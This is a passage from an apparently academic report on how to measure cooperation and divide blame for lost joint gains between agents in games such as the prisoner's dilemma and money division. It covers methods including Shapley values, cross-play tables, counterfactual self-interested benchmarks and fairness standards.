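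Evaluators should choose games by the size of the possible joint gain and report that size with the results. One simple measure is the largest gain over a stated baseline that all players can get at once, as a share of each player's payoff range. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3, a gain of 40 percent of the range. In a constant-sum game, the measure is always zero. Payoff ranges can include outcomes that nobody would choose, so evaluators should also report the raw payoffs.

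This measure requires every player to gain, so it is zero if even one player cannot. In large groups, an evaluator should also report how many players can gain without anyone losing, and by how much.

The score from random choices helps in interpreting the agents' score. With 100 outcomes and independent random payoffs, an outcome picked at random is Pareto efficient about 5 percent of the time with two players and 94 percent of the time with ten. Agents that reach efficient outcomes in 94 percent of games have therefore done very well with two players but no better than chance with ten.

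## Dividing responsibility for a pair's inefficiency

An efficiency score describes two agents' joint outcome, but an evaluator usually wants to know how cooperative one of them is. If a pair obtains only 60 percent of the possible surplus, the cause may be either agent, both, or a poor match between them. Sourbut and colleagues' measure of collective capability doesn't identify the cause, because it applies to the group as a whole.

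Before dividing the loss, the evaluator should subtract any part that private information made unavoidable, since neither agent could have prevented it.

### Replacing one agent

The simplest method is to replace one agent with a reference agent, keep its partner, and measure how much the score changes. This is common in research on ad hoc teamwork, the problem of building agents that can work with unfamiliar teammates, which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. *RecBayes* (2025) follows their procedure, which first scores the original team and then replaces a randomly chosen member with the agent under test.

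The result can depend heavily on the choice of replacement. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner and a tit-for-tat player end up defecting, for a total payoff of 2 per round. Replacing the extortioner with a second tit-for-tat player raises the total to 6. But replacing the tit-for-tat player with one that always cooperates raises it to 5.64, so by this test the victim's resistance is almost as responsible for the inefficiency as the extortion.

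*Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) averages over many replacements instead of picking one. An agent's *Exchange Value* is the expected change in a group's score when that agent replaces a randomly chosen one. The paper uses it to choose which agents in a dataset to imitate, such as drivers whose presence makes accidents less likely. The Exchange Values in a population always add up to zero, so they only rank agents against each other. If every agent wastes half the surplus with every partner, they all have an Exchange Value of zero, just as they would if they were all perfect.

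### Splitting a cross-play table

An evaluator who has tested agents in several pairings can try to separate individual effects from the effects of particular matches.

| Pair | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A with B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B with B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In example 1, each A contributes 0.45 to the score and each B contributes 0.25. Replacing a B with an A adds 0.2 whoever the partner is, so we can assign the gap between 0.7 and 0.9 to B.

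In example 2, both agents contribute 0.45 when paired with a copy of themselves, so the predicted score for the mixed pair is 0.9. The actual score is 0.6, and the 0.3 shortfall is due to the pairing rather than to either agent. Normative disagreement can produce this pattern, since two agents with different ideas of fairness may each do well with agents that share their view but not with each other.

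Average scores can hide this. If nine out of ten agents in example 2 are like A, A averages 0.87 with a random partner and B averages 0.63. If nine out of ten are like B, the averages are reversed. An evaluator who looked only at averages would blame whichever type was rarer. That may be reasonable for a driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right, but a way of dividing money isn't fair just because most agents use it.

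Psychologists use the *Social Relations Model* to split results in this way. When the two members of a pair share one score and nobody plays a copy of themselves, the method needs at least four participants. Three participants form only three pairs, and three individual effects can fit any three scores exactly, so nothing is left to attribute to the particular pairing.

In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, people in groups of four each negotiated with the other three. Their behavior was largely consistent across partners, but depended moderately on who the partner was. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, studied twins to separate the effects of a negotiator's own characteristics from those of the pairing. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent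 Negotiations* (2026) applies the model to a tournament in which one language model requests something that another holds.

Consistent behavior does not imply consistent efficiency, however. Both agents in example 2 might behave in exactly the same way with every partner.

### Shapley values and the reference agent

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a group's result among its members. Let $L(S)$ be the loss when the agents in $S$ act as they really did and reference agents replace the rest. With $n$ agents in a group $N$, agent $i$'s share of the loss is

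$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[L(S \cup \{i\}) - L(S)\bigr].$$

An agent's share of the responsibility for a pair's inefficiency is the average of the loss it adds when paired with a reference agent and the loss it adds when paired with its actual partner.

Suppose two agents are dividing 100 dollars. One demands 70, the other demands 50, and both get nothing. The table shows how the division of blame between them depends on the choice of reference agents.

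| Reference agents | Blame for demanding 70 | Blame for demanding 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand 50 | 100 | 0 |
| The first demands 70 and the second 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Each takes whatever its partner leaves | 50 | 50 |
| Both demand 30 | 20 | 40 |

In the last row, the agent that asked for half gets more of the blame, because the other agent's demand of 70 is exactly what a partner demanding 30 would leave. The shares add up to only 60 because the two reference agents would leave 40 dollars unclaimed.

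Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study agents that share a single reward. Their reference is the best that the replaced agents could do, given how the others act. They prove that no method of assigning blame can meet all four of these conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole loss.
- Agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
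- An agent that makes no difference gets no blame.
- An agent never gets more blame for changing its behavior in a way that leaves the group's result as good or better.

Shapley values fail the last condition. Suppose a hunter can pursue a stag, worth 10 points if a partner joins in and nothing otherwise, or catch a hare worth 2 alone. The partner stays at home. If the hunter pursues the stag, the pair gets nothing, and the hunter is blamed for 1 of the 10 points lost relative to the best outcome. If the hunter catches the hare, the pair gets 2, but the hunter is blamed for 4 of the 8 points lost. Training an agent to minimize its Shapley blame could therefore make the pair worse off. There is some logic to blaming the stag hunter less, since pursuing the stag gives the partner a chance to cooperate, but an evaluator has to decide whether that is worth rewarding.

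A simpler method is to blame each agent for however much of the loss it could have avoided by changing only its own behavior. This meets the last condition but can assign far too much or too little blame. When demands of 70 and 50 dollars are incompatible, it assigns each side blame for the full 100 dollars. Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested it on four agents that all made the wrong choice. It assigned each agent blame for the entire loss when any one agent could have fixed the problem alone, but assigned no blame when at least two had to change together.

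### Blame, beliefs and costs

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) bases an agent's blame for a bad outcome on how much the agent thought its action raised the probability of that outcome. It reduces the blame if the agent would have had to give up a lot to act differently.

When two agents make incompatible demands, each agent that expected this is fully to blame by this definition, because it would have lost nothing by asking for less. But an agent that was certain its partner would give way is not to blame at all. To avoid rewarding overconfidence, the evaluator can use the beliefs the agent *ought* to have had, as we do with a drunk driver who felt safe to drive. In bargaining, though, what an agent ought to expect its partner to demand depends partly on what the partner may reasonably demand.

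The definition also works poorly for groups. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, discuss 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so none of them can change the outcome alone and each has almost no blame, even though together they could have saved the lake. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blame first and then divide it among the fishermen using Shapley values. The group's blame depends on how hard it would have been to coordinate, so fishermen who share no language get little blame.

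In another of their examples, a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone wants to pass, because five members vote no. A member whose cost of switching votes is 500 gets a blame score of 0.120, while a member with the same beliefs but a cost of 2,000 gets 0.073. The lower score is sensible if the costs are real, but a negotiating agent could reduce its own blame by exaggerating how much a concession would hurt its principal.

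Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs and costs to use, and suggest that society may have to decide. They also discuss the philosopher Cooper's objection that blame is not always divisible, just as we cannot divide the flavor of a stew among its ingredients. The blame for the 0.3 that A and B lose in example 2 may well be indivisible in this way.

### Comparing an agent with a self-interested actor

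*Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) defines cooperation by contrast with what a self-interested actor would have brought about in the same circumstances. The measure takes the other agents' behavior as given and covers only a specified range of time and space, so the evaluator can find the self-interested benchmark by solving a single-agent decision problem.

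In a simple two-player version, an agent's score is its partner's payoff minus what the partner would have received if a self-interested actor had taken the agent's place. The table shows this score for single rounds of the running example games.

| Partner's behavior | Agent's behavior | Partner gets | Partner would get from a self-interested actor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | +3 |
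| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 1 insists on Bach | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Player 1 insists on Bach | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Demands 50 dollars | Demands 70 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Demands 70 dollars | Demands 50 | 0 | 70 | −70 |

Unlike the outcome test, this version separates cooperation from exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma. But it gives the highest score to an agent that cooperates with a defector. That sacrifice is not a Pareto improvement, so this version measures generosity more than a search for joint gains.

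The score also depends on the time horizon. Cooperating with a grim-trigger partner scores +3 if the evaluator considers one round. Over a long game it scores zero, because a patient self-interested actor would cooperate too. That zero is defensible, since cooperation under threat is weak evidence that an agent cares about its partner.

When both players insist on their favorite concert, both get negative scores. Player 2's score is worse only because of the units used for the payoffs. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by 3 changes player 1's score from −2 to −6 and leaves player 2's at −4. In the division of 100 dollars, the agent that asked for half gets the worse score because its partner asked for more. An agent can thus make its partner look less cooperative by demanding more.

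### What the record of a negotiation adds

A record of offers and replies can show who caused a loss when the final outcome does not. For each turn, an evaluator who knows both sides' payoffs can check whether some package was better for both than the current offer, and note who failed to propose it or rejected it. In Ali's voting experiment, such a record indicates that the proposer was responsible for the loss, not the voters.

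Cosentino and colleagues score each new offer in their car sales on two measures. The first adds up how far the agent moved toward what it believed its partner wanted, and the second averages how far it moved toward its own top priorities. An agent that scores well on both is trading, while one that scores well only on the first is giving something away. On turns when agents made concessions, their average gain on their own priorities was usually near zero or negative. The first measure relies on beliefs that a language model extracted from the agent's written reasoning, so it can mislead if that reasoning leaves out what the agent really believed.

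Records may also contain evidence of intention. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that whether one person helped another depends on both what they intended and what difference their action made. On this view, an agent that withholds a good package is more responsible for the loss than one that overlooks it.

Sometimes both agents have the same record. Suppose that in every round one agent offers a 70–30 split and the other offers 50–50, and time runs out before they agree. Each has repeatedly proposed a Pareto improvement on no deal and rejected the other's.

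### Who should have asked for less?

Either agent could have prevented this loss by asking for 20 dollars less. An evaluator needs a standard of fair division to say which one should have. Under a standard of equal gains, each side should get 50 dollars if disagreement leaves both with nothing, so the agent that held out for 70 is at fault. If that agent's principal could have got 40 dollars elsewhere, the equal-gains division is 70 and 30, and the other agent is at fault. An evaluator can apply the Pareto criterion without choosing between efficient divisions, but has to make that choice to attribute the failure to one side.

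One way to avoid the choice is to blame both sides equally. This is a fair description of a single clash when nobody has agreed on a standard, but it treats an agent that demands 99 dollars the same as a partner that demands 2. Testing each agent with many partners helps, because an agent that demands 99 will clash with nearly all of them. But the standard then depends on which partners are chosen. If 80 percent of them demand 50 and the rest demand 30, an agent that demands 70 fails 80 percent of the time. An agent that demands 50 never fails with those partners, but it always fails if every partner demands 70.

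An evaluator could instead blame only demands that no impartial rule supports. In Stastny and colleagues' game with equilibria at (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule that respects Pareto improvements favors (1, 11), provided the payoffs are in comparable units, so an agent that insists on it is at fault. But in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the utilitarian rule supports one concert and the egalitarian rule supports the other, so neither player is to blame if they insist on different concerts and lose everything. Blame also depends on which rules the evaluator accepts. When two agents divide money, the utilitarian rule allows every split, so including it would excuse any demand. Leaving it out is a judgment about fairness, though a weaker one than choosing a single rule.

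The evaluator might also blame whichever side refuses a neutral procedure, such as a coin toss between the two proposals. A coin toss seems fair in Bach or Stravinsky, where the options are fixed. When agents choose their own demands, it rewards the agent that demands more, so the other agent has a good reason to refuse. A toss between 70–30 and 50–50 gives the first agent 60 dollars on average, and an initial demand of 90 would have raised that average to 70.

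Safe Pareto improvements are a better test of this kind because they do not change either side's demands. In the desert example, a government that refuses to leave its army at home is responsible for the difference between war, at (−3, −3), and a clash without armies, at (1, 1), unless it has good reason to fear that the other side will demand more as a result. The evaluator can assign this responsibility without deciding who should have the oil. But the method can assign responsibility only for the part of the loss that the safe improvement would have prevented. In a simple division of money, an efficient split can leave either side with nothing, so the minimum that renegotiation guarantees is worth zero to both. Agreeing to that minimum would not have saved any of the 100 dollars.
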